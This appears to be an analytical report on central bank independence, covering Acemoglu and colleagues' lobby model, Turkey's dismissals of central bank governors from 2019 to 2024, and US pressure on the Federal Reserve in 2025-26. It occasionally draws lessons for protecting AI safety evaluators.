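Their reason for expecting a difference comes from a simple model in which a lobby, for example firms that want cheap credit, rewards a politician for inflationary policy. The politician gives the citizens' welfare a weight of λ and the reward a weight of 1 − λ. Stronger constraints mean a higher λ. Reform adds a cost of ρ to each point of inflation, which the lobby has to make up for. In equilibrium, with one of their parameters set to 1 for simplicity,

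π = α − (λη + ρ)/(1 − λ)

or zero if that is negative. Here α is the lobby's gain from the first point of inflation and η is the citizens' loss from each point. Suppose that both are 10 and that reform raises ρ from 0 to 2 (the numbers are invented).

| Weight on citizens (λ) | Inflation before reform | Inflation after reform | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
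| 0.4 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When λ is low, the lobby needs only a small reward to compensate the politician for the extra cost. As λ rises, rewards count for less and the same reform has a larger effect. Once λ is high enough, the politician would not have chosen inflation even without the reform.

The data partly match. Across all 52 countries, reform had no statistically significant effect on inflation. Inflation fell in countries with medium constraints but not in those with strong constraints. Among the countries that changed their law, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that inflation in the medium group fell by 24 percentage points, starting from the sample's average of 58%. However, a few hyperinflations pull that average up. Starting from the median rate of 8%, the same estimate implies a fall of 11 points, which is larger than the rate itself. The estimate therefore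 applies to countries with severe inflation rather than to the typical country.

The result for weak constraints is less certain. The authors illustrate it with Zimbabwe, which was not in their sample. In 1995, partly under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, Zimbabwe gave its central bank its own budget and a single goal of controlling inflation, and then had hyperinflation under Robert Mugabe. The weak group in the statistics has only eight countries. Inflation fell after reform in China and Guyana but kept drifting upwards in Guatemala and Nepal. In several versions of the test, the authors couldn't rule out that reform works as well under weak constraints as under medium ones. The gap between the two groups narrowed further when they measured institutions by the rule of law or the control of corruption.

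Reform had no visible effect where constraints are strongest, although Keefer and Stasavage had found that legal independence helps more as checks and balances get stronger. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that such countries had little inflation to begin with. Britain's, for example, was already low before the Bank of England became independent in the late 1990s. If they are right, the finding is little help in judging how well the law would protect a central bank in a rich democracy whose leader did want to override it, because few leaders there tried during those years.

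### Distortion in other policies

A government that loses control of the central bank may look for another way to get what it wanted, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the seesaw effect. They found that in countries with medium constraints, government spending rose by about 1% of GDP as soon as the central bank became more independent. Spending didn't change in countries with weak or strong constraints, where inflation hadn't clearly fallen either.

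Colombia is their best example. In the 1970s President Misael Pastrana, whose election had been disputed, built support by having the central bank give easy credit to favoured firms, and inflation rose. In the 1990s President Ernesto Samper needed support after news broke that a drug cartel had given him large sums. By then the central bank was independent, so he raised public sector wages and military spending instead. The central bank tightened policy, which largely offset the effect on inflation.

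The paper acknowledges that the statistical evidence for the seesaw effect is weaker than the evidence on inflation, and governments might have raised spending for other reasons. Still, the central bank under Samper kept and used its powers, and the president found the money elsewhere. A government could similarly leave an AI safety evaluator's threshold finding alone but change what the company has to do about it.

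Politicians can also get around the law by packing the central bank's board. Legal indices don't measure this because they record who has the right to appoint members but not whom they appoint.

### Cause and effect

None of these studies assigned central bank laws at random, and the Congressional Research Service lists reverse causation first among critics' objections. Cukierman and colleagues found signs of it in their own data. High turnover of governors predicted higher inflation in the following decade, but high inflation also predicted higher turnover. By their estimate, a country with 50% inflation would have about 0.18 more changes of governor a year in the following decade than one with stable prices. They describe a vicious circle in which inflation discredits the central bank and makes it easier for the government to control. That seems plausible, and it means the turnover figures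 partly measure the damage inflation does to central banks.

Laws also change for reasons connected with inflation. Romelli found that episodes of inflation influence central bank reforms, as do elections, earlier reforms and pressure from neighbouring countries. Argentina tied its currency to the dollar shortly before making its central bank independent, so nobody can say how much of the fall in inflation was due to the central bank law. In Bolivia, Chile and Greece, inflation began to fall some years before the reform. Acemoglu and colleagues tested for this pattern in the medium group as a whole and found no sign of it. This makes their result more credible, but the test can't separate the effect of a central bank law from that of other measures that came into force in the same year. They call their estimates correlations and warn against reading them as causal.

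A country may also have both low inflation and a strong law because its voters dislike inflation. Posen thought the financial sector's opposition to inflation produced both. Japan had one of the lowest scores for legal independence in the 1980s but only 3% inflation, which Cukierman and colleagues put down to a finance ministry strongly opposed to inflation. Following the same country over time removes the effect of such attitudes if they are permanent, but not if voters lose patience with inflation and elect a government that both passes the law and stops printing money.

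A governor who gives in to private pressure, or complies before any is applied, and then serves a full term will look independent by every measure except perhaps inflation. Researchers can detect this only where somebody kept a record, as with US presidents' contacts with Fed officials. Even the political departures that Bolhuis and colleagues identified include only cases in which a government replaced someone. If pressure usually succeeds before that point, the cross-country figures understate how often governments get their way.

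The data are also limited to periods in which institutions were fairly stable. Acemoglu and colleagues gave each country a single grade for the constraints on its executive, averaged over 1972 to 2004, because the yearly figures contain too many errors. A country whose courts and legislature later stop restraining the president keeps its old grade. Turkey is in their medium group, where reform seemed to work best, and its inflation did fall when it made its central bank more independent. But its president began dismissing the bank's governors in 2019, well after the period the grade covers.

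## Turkey, 2018 to 2026: serial dismissals of central bank governors

Between July 2019 and February 2024, five governors of Turkey's central bank left before their terms ended. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed four of them, and the fifth announced that she had asked to go. Erdoğan has led Turkey since 2003, first as prime minister. He holds that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists believe they reduce it.

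The legal texts suggest that the 2019 dismissal falls somewhere between two possibilities. One is that the law still protected governors and the president broke it without anyone stopping him. The other is that he had already changed the law, in which case Turkey mainly shows how easily a government can remove such protection.

### The law until 2018

Turkey gave its central bank control over its own policy tools in 2001, after a banking collapse and in a year when the economy shrank by 5.3%. Hürriyet Daily News' *A brief history of Central Bank independence in Turkey* describes the bank as only nominally independent before the reform. The reform changed 14 articles of the central bank law and repealed 7, according to Austria's central bank, the OeNB. One aim was to match the European Union's treaty rules on central banks.

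Law 1211, the *Türkiye Cumhuriyet Merkez Bankası Kanunu* (published in the Resmî Gazete, the official gazette, in 1970), governs Turkey's central bank. Under Article 4, the bank's main goal is price stability, and the bank alone chooses the policy and tools to achieve it, but it sets the inflation target jointly with the government.

Until July 2018, under Article 25, the cabinet appointed the governor for five years and could reappoint him. Article 28 allows removal only if the governor breaks the rules on outside jobs and shareholdings, or if circumstances permanently prevent him from doing his job. Refusing to cut interest rates is not a ground for removal. Article 29 gives the deputy governors the same protection. The removal rule is not marked as amended, so it apparently predates the 2001 reform. It is presumably why Cukierman and colleagues scored Turkey far above the United States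 on dismissal.

The rules on the rate-setting committee were weaker. The committee has seven seats, for the governor, four deputies, one member of the bank's board and one outside expert. The shareholders elect the board, and the Treasury must hold at least 51% of the shares. The government therefore influenced appointments to nearly every seat, and the committee could resist the government only while its members were hard to remove.

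### What changed in July 2018

On 9 July 2018, Erdoğan was sworn in under a new constitution that abolished the post of prime minister and gave executive power to the president. Shortly before the ceremony, the outgoing government published Decree-Law 703, which deleted the clause on the central bank governor's appointment and five-year term. "When you scrap the five-year term you remove this shield," the former central banker Uğur Gürses said in Free Malaysia Today's *Turkey removes clause on five-year term for central bank governor* (2018). The lira fell, then recovered when an adviser to Erdoğan promised that governors would still serve five years, but the new rules set the term at four years.

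The decree-law changed how Article 28 works without amending it. The article requires the government to remove a governor by the same procedure it uses to appoint one. Under the old system, a cabinet decree needed the signatures of the prime minister, all the ministers and the president. Central Banking's *Erdoğan tightens grip on central bank with sweeping decree* reports that the July changes moved several such powers from the prime minister or the cabinet to the president. After that, the president could dismiss a governor with only his own signature.

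The lost signatures may have been a weaker check than their number suggests, since one party held all the ministries, but they were probably some check in earlier years. According to the risk consultancy RANE's *Turkey a case study in economic policymaking under increased political centralization* (2024), other senior figures in Erdoğan's party kept some influence over economic policy until the mid-2010s, and many of them favoured orthodox policies.

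Presidential Decree 3, on the appointment of senior officials, followed a day later (Resmî Gazete, *Üst Kademe Kamu Yöneticileri ile Kamu Kurum ve Kuruluşlarında Atama Usûllerine Dair*, 2018). Article 4 lets the president dismiss anyone on an attached list before their term ends. The list includes the central bank's governor and deputy governors and the head of the statistics office. However, Article 7 exempts fixed-term posts, which appear on a separate list. When Erdoğan appointed Fatih Karahan as governor in 2024, the official notice cited Article 7 (Yetkin Report, 2024). This suggests that the government regards the governorship as a fixed-term post, in which case Article 4's power to dismiss at will wouldn't apply to it.

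### Did the dismissals break the law?

Erdoğan was open about why he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in 2019. He said he had told the governor several times to cut interest rates, and "He didn't do what was necessary" (translation from Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Read on its own, Article 28 forbids dismissing a governor for this reason.

Presidential Decree 3 can't make the dismissals lawful. Under the constitution, as quoted in a petition in *Esas Sayısı : 2021/89*, a case at Anayasa Mahkemesi (Turkey's Constitutional Court), a statute prevails over a conflicting presidential decree. Members of parliament likewise argued in the same court's *Esas Sayısı : 2020/58*, a case about a decree on membership of the central bank's board, that such a decree cannot repeal an earlier statute.

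The government's 2024 notice removing Hafize Gaye Erkan cited another legal basis, supplementary Article 35 of Decree-Law 375. Older decree-laws like this one rank as statutes, so the constitutional rule that statutes prevail over presidential decrees doesn't settle the conflict with the central bank law. The government can argue that the article lets the president dismiss governors. A dismissed governor could reply that a specific rule about central bank governors takes precedence over a general one about senior officials.

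The courts were too slow to help. On 11 October 2023 the Constitutional Court annulled several provisions of Presidential Decree 3, in a case from 2018, but Article 4 stayed in the text. In June 2024 the court published a ruling that annulled parts of Decree-Law 703, but by then all five governors had left office. A July 2026 copy of Law 1211 still includes Article 28 and lists the clause on the governor's appointment and term as repealed.

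So the dismissal of Çetinkaya, at least, broke the for-cause rule as written, though it is unclear whether another provision excused the breach. By then Erdoğan had also removed most of the protections that made the rule hard to break. Turkey is therefore weak evidence of how full statutory protection would hold up against a determined president, because its governors no longer had it in 2019. It is much better evidence that a for-cause rule does little by itself when one person both appoints and dismisses governors and no court acts in time. Anyone drafting similar protection for AI safety evaluators would need to guard the appointment clause as carefully as the removal clause.

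### The five departures

| Governor | Left office | Reason given | Policy rate | Successor's first change | Lira on the next trading day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murat Çetinkaya | 6 July 2019 | Did not cut rates when told to | 24% | Cut to 19.75%, July 2019 | Down 3% |
| Murat Uysal | 7 November 2020 | None | 10.25% | Rise to 15%, November 2020 | Up about 5% |
| Naci Ağbal | 20 March 2021 | None | 19% | Cut to 18%, September 2021 | Down about 8% |
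| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | 9 June 2023 | None | 8.5% | Rise to 15%, June 2023 | Little change, after a steep fall that week |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | 3 February 2024 | Her own request, after press allegations about her family | 45% | Rise to 50%, March 2024 | Little change |

Çetinkaya had raised the rate to 24% in September 2018, during a currency crisis. Inflation then fell from about 25% to below 16%, and Erdoğan wanted the rate lowered. Uysal, until then a deputy governor, cut it by 4.25 points within three weeks of taking office, and to 8.25% by May 2020. The lira lost roughly 30% of its value in 2020, although state banks were selling the central bank's dollars to support it.

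Erdoğan then dismissed Uysal too, although Uysal had delivered the cuts. He appointed Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister, who raised the rate to 15%, then 17%. The lira recovered from about 8.5 per dollar to almost 7. On 18 March 2021 Ağbal raised the rate to 19%, an increase twice as large as most analysts expected. Erdoğan dismissed him two days later, after four and a half months in the job. When markets opened the following Monday, the lira fell about 15% at one point.

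The next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, was a former member of parliament for Erdoğan's party who had criticised high interest rates in a newspaper column. He waited six months before his first cut, in September 2021. On 14 October, Erdoğan removed three members of the rate-setting committee: the deputy governors Semih Tümen and Uğur Namık Küçük, and the outside expert Abdullah Yavaş. The lira fell to a record low. A week later the committee cut the rate by two percentage points. Article 29 should have protected the two deputies, as Article 28 should have protected the governor.

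Erkan's departure was different. The press had reported that her family was interfering in how the bank was run, which she denied. She announced her resignation, citing a campaign against her and the need to protect her family, but according to the official notice, the president had removed her. Her deputy, Karahan, took over and kept her policy of high interest rates, so if Erdoğan wanted her gone, it was probably for some other reason.

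The lira's movements suggest that investors cared more about where interest rates were going than about the governor's independence. They sold the lira when Erdoğan dismissed governors who had kept rates high, and bought it when he dismissed Uysal, although that was just as much an attack on a fixed term. The rise after Uysal's dismissal may partly reflect other news, since Erdoğan's son-in-law, the finance minister, announced his own resignation the same weekend. Even so, how investors react to an override seems to depend on the policy they expect to follow, so they will not punish every breach of independence.

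Turkey does badly on governor turnover, the usual measure of central bank independence. The governor changed five times in the roughly 8.4 years between July 2018 and early December 2026, or 0.6 times a year, far above the warning threshold of 0.2 to 0.25 that Cukierman and colleagues suggested. The four governors who took office and left between July 2019 and February 2024 lasted just under 14 months on average, about as long as Argentina's did between 1950 and 1989.

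But this figure combines two kinds of dismissal. Interest rates fell after Çetinkaya and Ağbal left, but rose after the other three did. An economist looking only at the turnover rate could not tell that Erdoğan sometimes changed governors to let the bank fight inflation.

### A policy that reacts to inflation the wrong way round

Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee, three economists at Bilkent University in Ankara, treat the whole period as a natural experiment. In most countries, a central bank changes its interest rate because the economy has changed, so it is hard to isolate what the rate itself does. In Turkey the government changed the way the bank reacted to inflation, and did so because of a belief about economics. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee (2022), in *Exchange Rate and Inflation Under Weak Monetary Policy*, describe that reaction with a standard formula, which in its simplest form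 is:

i = r + π* + φ(π − π*)

Here i is the policy rate, r is the normal interest rate after inflation, π is inflation and π* is the target. The number φ measures how strongly the bank reacts when inflation misses the target. If φ is above 1, the bank raises its rate by more than inflation has risen, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and demand slows. Economists call this the Taylor principle. With r at 2%, a target of 5% and invented values for φ, the formula gives these policy rates:

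| Reaction (φ) | Policy rate at 20% inflation | Policy rate at 40% inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 29.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| −0.2 | 4% | 0% |

In the middle row, the bank raises its rate by less than inflation rises. A borrower's interest rate is 5.5 points below inflation at first and 15.5 points below it later, so the incentive to borrow and spend grows with inflation. In the last row, the bank cuts its rate as inflation rises. Gürkaynak and colleagues find that Turkey's φ fell below 1 and eventually became negative.

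Erdoğan's view resembles a respectable argument in economic theory. In the long run, nominal interest rates roughly equal the real rate plus expected inflation, so a country with permanently low rates must also have low inflation. Some economists infer that a central bank could lower inflation by promising to keep rates low permanently. Gürkaynak and colleagues reply that this works only if people believe that the bank has also lowered its inflation target. Otherwise, as happened in Turkey, people will conclude that the bank has stopped reacting to inflation and will expect more of it.

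A leader who believes that interest rate cuts reduce inflation is hard to deter, and if inflation rises after a cut, he may blame something else. Gürkaynak and colleagues take Erdoğan's belief as given, though it may have been both sincere and convenient.

### From the cuts of 2021 to the inflation of 2022

Between September and December 2021 the bank cut its policy rate from 19% to 14%, while inflation was about four times the 5% target. A dollar cost less than 9 lira before the first cut and more than 18 on 20 December. Official inflation rose from just under 20% in September to 36% in December, and peaked at 85.5% in October 2022. The bank cut its policy rate again that autumn, and had it at 9% by November.

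The government tried to stop the lira's fall without raising interest rates. On 20 December Erdoğan announced protected deposits, a scheme that compensated savers with lira deposits if the currency fell by more than the interest they earned. If a saver deposited 1,000 lira for a year at 14% and the price of a dollar rose by 50%, the bank would pay 140 lira in interest and the state would add 360. The lira recovered sharply within hours of the announcement.

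In effect, the state had given savers free insurance against its own monetary policy. They no longer needed to buy dollars, but each further fall in the lira added to the cost to the public. The Treasury paid part of it and the central bank paid the rest with newly created money. At its peak in August 2023, the scheme covered more than 3 trillion lira, about a quarter of all bank deposits. The central bank stopped nearly all new accounts and renewals only in August 2025.

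The central bank also sold dollars to support the lira. It announced five rounds of sales in December 2021 and continued its support less openly afterwards. Opposition politicians had already made a slogan of the $128 billion they said it had spent in 2019 and 2020. By the May 2023 election, its reserves were well below zero after subtracting the currency it had borrowed from commercial banks and other central banks.

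Low policy rates didn't reliably make borrowing cheap. Economic Policy's *Unorthodox Monetary Policy Leads to Rising Inflation and a Depreciating Currency*, a summary of work by Gürkaynak and colleagues, reports that long-term interest rates rose on government debt and consumer loans. The theory of time inconsistency predicts this market penalty. But in 2022 the authorities began requiring commercial banks to hold more government bonds, and yields on those bonds then fell far below inflation. A government with enough power over its banks can thus suppress part of the penalty, at least for a time.

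Voters didn't punish Erdoğan much either. The economy grew by about 11% in 2021 and more than 5% in 2022, which fits Bolhuis and colleagues' finding that growth rises temporarily after governors are replaced for political reasons. Erdoğan won another term in May 2023, when inflation was still close to 40%.

### The return to high rates in 2023

After the election, Erdoğan appointed Mehmet Şimşek, whom investors trusted, as finance minister and replaced Kavcıoğlu with Erkan, a former executive at an American bank. He made Kavcıoğlu head of the banking regulator. The policy rate rose from 8.5% in June 2023 to 45% in January 2024, and Karahan raised it to 50% in March. Inflation rose to 75% in May 2024 before it began to fall.

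No new legal protection explains this. Turkey did not restore the governor's old term and appointment clause, and Erdoğan could still dismiss her with one signature. He said in June 2023 that his view of interest rates was unchanged, but that he had accepted the steps Şimşek would take. By then the low-rate policy was hurting him more. The reserves were gone, and the protected deposits would become ruinously expensive if the lira collapsed again. The election was also over, so he had less to gain from cheap loans.

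Ağbal and Karahan also fared differently after raising rates under the same president and much the same rules. In March 2025 the lira came under pressure after the police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival. The central bank sold large amounts of foreign currency, and in April it raised its policy rate from 42.5% to 46%. Karahan kept his job, whereas Erdoğan had dismissed Ağbal four years earlier within two days of a smaller rise.

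The government had come to support higher rates in 2023, or at least tolerated them, so this episode doesn't show that the bank had regained its independence. A central bank can still bring inflation down if it can keep interest rates high only as long as the president allows it. But investors and wage earners have to guess how long he will allow it. If they expect him to stop, they will keep demanding higher yields and wages, and more people will lose their jobs for the same fall in inflation.

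### Rates and inflation in late 2026

By December 2026 Karahan had been governor for 34 months, longer than anyone since Çetinkaya. In October his committee cut the policy rate from 37% to 36% after holding it at five meetings in a row, according to Qazinform's *Türkiye's Central Bank lowers policy rate to 36% after 5 consecutive holds*. The next decision was due on 10 December (Hürriyet Daily News, *Central Bank to release final Inflation report on Nov 12*, 2026), and analysts at Citi expected no change.

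Official inflation was 30.08% in November. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's inflation edges back above 30%, but underlying trend eases* reports that it had dipped below 30% in September for the first time in nearly five years. The central bank has repeatedly been too optimistic. In late 2025 it aimed for 16% at the end of 2026, according to Reporter.gr's *Τουρκία*. By November 2026 it forecast 29.5%, and blamed supply disruptions from the Iran war and wider geopolitical tensions. It expected 21% at the end of 2027, six percentage points more than it had three months earlier.

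How strict this policy is depends on which inflation figures are right. ENAG, a group of independent Turkish economists, put November's inflation at 44.57%, according to Euronews' *Kasımda yıllık enflasyon* (2026). The policy rate is about 6 points above the official figure but more than 8 points below ENAG's. If ENAG's figures are closer to the truth, the policy rate has not yet exceeded annual inflation, even after the return to orthodox policy.

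Banks actually pay a rate higher than 36%. Analysts at the Dutch bank ING wrote that the central bank's recent liquidity measures had raised its effective cost of funding above the policy rate. Central banks do this for ordinary technical reasons, but they can also use it to tighten policy without announcing a rate rise, as Turkey's central bank has done before.

### How much the 2018 change explains

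The new presidential system, rather than Erdoğan's wishes, could explain the dismissals, and the timing supports this. From 2001 to 2016, three governors in a row served their full five-year terms. The first dismissal came within a year after the new system took effect. The old rules, which set a fixed term and required many signatures, seem to have protected governors' jobs.

The legal protections shielded the bank's decisions much less well. *Erosion of Central Bank independence in Turkey* (Demiralp Yılankaya and Demiralp Cuda, 2019) finds that political pressure on the bank grew over the preceding decade and that the bank gave in to it, although the law guaranteed the bank control over its policy tools. The paper connects this to the government taking control of state institutions because it now had more to lose if it left office. Gürkaynak and colleagues date the weakening of Turkey's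 institutions to around 2011, seven years before Decree-Law 703, when the country's inflation and exchange rate began to diverge from those of other emerging economies.

In 2017, Turkey's central bank left its main policy rate at 8% and made commercial banks borrow through an emergency window, where they eventually paid 12.75%. This tightened policy without raising the rate that politicians talked about. It could have been a clever defence of independence or a sign that independence was already gone, but the bank would hardly have done it if it had felt free to raise the main rate.

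Before 2018, Turkey's central bank governors kept their posts and the bank kept its legal powers, but its decisions were already moving towards the government's wishes. After 2018 the governors lost their posts as well. The legal change explains the dismissals better than the inflation. Even the dismissals can't be attributed to it alone, because the presidential system weakened parliament and the cabinet at the same time, and nobody can separate the effect of one deleted clause from the effects of those other changes.

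Weak courts are a necessary part of the explanation, since a judge could have applied Article 28, yet none of the five governors returned to office. *"Is the Turkish Central Bank Independent?" as an Uninteresting Question* (2020), published on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, makes a broader version of this argument. It treats the bank's decline as a symptom of competitive authoritarianism, in which a regime holds contested elections but tilts them in its own favour. On this view, it makes little sense to study the central bank law separately. The argument is persuasive for the dismissals, but the regime was no less authoritarian in 2023, when interest rates began to rise. Weak institutions therefore explain why Erdoğan could choose monetary policy, but not which policy he chose.

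External shocks explain less of Turkey's inflation. The pandemic, the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the Iran war all pushed up Turkish prices, and some of the 85.5% inflation peak is surely due to imported energy. But other emerging economies also faced the first two shocks. Gürkaynak and colleagues calculate that between 2003 and September 2021, the dollar rose by about 420% against the lira but only about 30% against the average emerging-market currency. The lira fell most sharply in late 2021, before the invasion. Government debt wasn't the cause either, at least at first. It was low and stable relative to GDP, and investors did not price in much risk of default.

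Most of the dates fit a simpler pattern, in which Erdoğan tolerated high interest rates when the lira was in danger, as in 2018, late 2020 and 2023, and dismissed Çetinkaya and Ağbal once their policies had calmed the markets. Two dismissals are too few to prove a rule, but if the pattern holds, a governor is safest while inflation is a visible emergency, and Karahan will be at greater risk of dismissal as he brings it down. His four-year term ends in February 2028, and the next presidential election is due by May of that year.

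## The United States, 2025 to 2026: pressure on the Federal Reserve and what happened to interest rates

From early 2025, President Trump used most of the known methods of attacking a central bank against the Fed, though he did not change the law or cut the Fed's funds. By early December 2026 he had a Fed chair he had chosen, but the policy rate was a quarter of a percentage point higher than on the day he nominated the chair. Unlike Erdoğan, Trump had needed other people's cooperation at nearly every step.

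### Demands and threats in 2025

Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited at least 100 statements in which Trump or his deputies attacked Fed chair Jerome Powell and pressed him to cut rates (*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, March 2026). In April 2025 Trump wrote that Powell's "termination cannot come fast enough", and in June he said he might have to "force something".

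On 23 July Trump said that rates should be three percentage points lower and that this would save the country $1 trillion a year. That figure is roughly right if the government refinances all its debt and long-term rates fall as far as the Fed's, since each point would then save about 1.2% of GDP a year. So Trump was openly asking the Fed to reduce the government's interest bill.

A week later the Fed held its rate at 4.25 to 4.5%. Two governors whom Trump had appointed in his first term, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted for a quarter-point cut. On 1 August Trump called on the Board to "assume control" if Powell kept refusing to lower rates. The same day he dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose post had no for-cause protection, and said that Powell should go too, but Powell remained in office.

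The for-cause rule was probably the main reason. Trump's officials went looking for a cause, as if they needed one. On 2 July William Pulte, who runs the Federal Housing Finance Agency, asked Congress to investigate Powell over the renovation of the Fed's headquarters, and hinted that this would allow Trump to remove him. In December Trump talked about suing Powell for "gross incompetence". Erdoğan also faced a written rule against dismissing a governor over policy, but he openly gave the governor's failure to cut rates as his reason. Presumably the two presidents expected different things from their judges.

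### How investors reacted

Economists can use federal funds futures to measure how far investors expect political pressure on the Fed to succeed. These contracts pay out according to the average policy rate in a given month. Their price is 100 minus the rate traders expect, so a price of 97.75 means an expected rate of 2.25%. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2023), by Bianchi, Gómez-Cram, Kind and Kung, compares futures prices just before and just after each tweet in which Trump criticised the Fed during his first term. The time between the two prices is so short that other news is unlikely to explain the average change.

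They found that the expected policy rate fell after the tweets, with larger falls for later months. An early version of the study put the cumulative effect at roughly 0.1 percentage points. Share prices rose and long-term government bond yields fell. Investors apparently thought that the Fed would give way a little, though they could have been wrong. The study also offers statistical evidence that the tweets affected actual policy, but that evidence depends on stronger assumptions than the comparison of prices minutes apart.

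Threats to dismiss Powell had a different effect. On 21 April 2025, after Trump had attacked him again, the S&P 500 share index fell by 2.4%, the dollar dropped to a three-year low, and long-term bond yields rose. Investors were also worried about tariffs that week, so the threat explains only part of these moves. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. The effect was easier to isolate on 16 July, when news broke that Trump had shown Republican members of Congress a draft dismissal letter. Shares and the dollar fell at once, and the yield on 30-year government bonds rose above 5%. Within about an hour Trump called a dismissal highly unlikely unless Powell had to leave for fraud, and most of the losses disappeared.

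Bond yields fell when a tweet made a small rate cut more likely but rose in response to the threat of a dismissal, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. Higher yields would have defeated Trump's aim of making government debt cheaper.

The market reaction may have deterred Trump from dismissing Powell, since he backed down soon after both episodes, though he may never have intended to do it. Market worries didn't stop the later criminal investigation. According to Axios' *Subpoenas against Fed chair Powell tossed in a scathing opinion*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Trump in January 2026 that the investigation had "made a mess" and threatened financial markets. Prosecutors continued for another three months.

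### An ally on the Board

In August 2025 Federal Reserve governor Adriana Kugler resigned, a few months before her term ended. Trump filled her seat with Stephen Miran, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed him by 48 votes to 47. He took unpaid leave from the White House instead of resigning, so he voted on interest rates while he could still expect to return to a job under the president.

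No statute prevented this, but the size of the committee limited its effect. At Miran's first meeting, in September, the Fed cut its rate by a quarter of a point, and he alone voted for half a point (Federal Reserve, 2025). He asked for a bigger cut again in October, while the Kansas City Reserve Bank president, Jeff Schmid, wanted no cut.

The Fed cut rates three times in the last four months of 2025, by a total of 0.75 percentage points. An effect of political pressure is harder to rule out for these cuts than for any later decision. Employment growth had weakened, which is a normal reason to cut, but inflation was still above target. The Fed had already begun cutting before Trump returned to office, lowering rates by a full point in late 2024. The 2025 cuts amounted to a quarter of the three points Trump had asked for, and the committee might have made them without any pressure. Boasberg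 wrote that the Fed had followed an independent course, but he was deciding why prosecutors had issued subpoenas and didn't need to establish whether pressure had influenced any vote.

Waller's votes alone can't show whether he was following the data or trying to please Trump. When he dissented in favor of a cut in July 2025, he was a possible successor to Powell, so he had a motive to vote as Trump wanted. Employment figures published two days later were weak enough to support his vote. By November 2026, Trump had given the job to someone else, and Waller was arguing for a half-point rise. He may have followed the data both times, or he may have changed his position because he no longer had anything to gain.

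### The criminal investigation

In January 2026 the office of Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, served two subpoenas on the Fed's Board. One demanded records about the renovation, which was far over budget, and the other concerned Powell's Senate testimony about it. Grand jury investigations are normally secret, but Powell made this one public on 11 January and said its stated reasons were pretexts for punishing the Fed over interest rates. The Fed then asked the court to quash the subpoenas.

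Courts presume that a grand jury investigation is proper, and prosecutors usually don't have to show that a crime probably happened. Both sides accepted that a court may still quash a subpoena if its "sole or dominant purpose" is improper. Under Boasberg's approach, the stronger the evidence of an improper purpose, the more the government must show to support a proper one.

The Fed had plenty of evidence of an improper purpose, including Trump's statements, the fact that the investigation followed Pulte's letter and Trump's endorsement of it, and the investigations of other people Trump had named as enemies. The government argued that the cost overrun raised the possibility of fraud and that Powell's testimony contained "possible discrepancies", which it did not identify. The Fed's inspector general had already audited the project without raising concerns about fraud. Boasberg offered to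 review further evidence in private, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to reveal their case to the Fed, but they declined.

On 11 March Judge Boasberg quashed both subpoenas, writing that the government had "no evidence whatsoever that Powell committed any crime other than displeasing the President". *Justice Department drops criminal probe of Fed chair Powell* (Rugaber and Tucker, 2026) reports that a prosecutor had conceded at a closed hearing that the government had so far found no evidence of a crime. Pirro's office asked Boasberg to reconsider, but he refused because it had brought no new evidence (JURIST, *US federal judge will not reconsider quashed subpoenas*).

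The law on Fed independence contributed to this result, although it contains nothing about subpoenas. Boasberg cited the for-cause rule and the rules on how the rate-setting committee is composed to show that the president and his appointees may not interfere in monetary policy, and he reasoned that they therefore may not do so indirectly through a criminal investigation. Feldman (2026), in *US Courts Are Starting to Call Pretext What It Is*, sees this as an application of a general constitutional principle. *Overrun and Overreach*, a more critical commentary by the law firm Ifrah Law, describes the decision as a new extension of judicial power over the executive. Both have a point, because the principle is old but, as Boasberg acknowledged, no earlier case had applied it to federal prosecutors who pressed the head of an independent agency to give in or resign.

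A harassment argument alone might have been enough to win, since prosecutors may not choose a target out of malice, whatever office the target holds. But without a statute that puts interest rates outside the president's control, pressing an official to change policy looks much more like ordinary management of a subordinate.

The ruling also depended on Trump's habit of saying what he wanted in public. If a president had given the same hints by telephone, the Fed would have had little evidence, and the presumption in favour of prosecutors would probably have held. The decision therefore offers only weak reassurance about a more discreet government. Other courts also need not follow it, because it came from a single trial judge. Pirro later asked Boasberg to erase the ruling because she had closed the case. He refused in June, reasoning that any losing party could otherwise remove an unwelcome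 precedent by giving up.

### One senator's vote

The ruling stopped the subpoenas but not the investigation. Pirro promised to appeal, which could have taken months. Prosecutors also turned up unannounced at the Fed's building site, where staff sent them away.

By then the investigation was also hindering Trump's effort to replace Powell, whose term as chair ended on 15 May. In January Trump had nominated Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, for the job. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, refused to support any confirmation until the Justice Department dropped the case. Republicans had only two more seats than Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, so if Tillis and all the Democrats voted against Warsh, the vote would be tied and the nomination would not advance.

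A delay in confirming Powell's successor would have hurt Trump more than the Fed. Bloomberg's *Judge Rejects Subpoenas of Fed in Powell Case; DOJ to Appeal* (2026) reported that Powell could remain a governor until January 2028 and might keep leading the rate-setting committee until the Senate confirmed a successor. Trump needed the Senate to act, so its inaction protected the Fed, as the theory of veto players predicts.

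On 24 April Pirro closed the investigation and said that the Fed's inspector general would examine the costs instead. Two days later Tillis said he was ready to proceed. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, quotes him as relying on assurances from the Justice Department that the case was "completely and fully settled". The timing, three weeks before Powell's term as chair ended, suggests that Tillis's vote played a larger part than the ruling in ending the investigation, especially since Pirro had responded to the ruling by promising to fight on. The ruling still helped, because it gave Tillis a judge's finding to cite and made it embarrassing for the department to continue.

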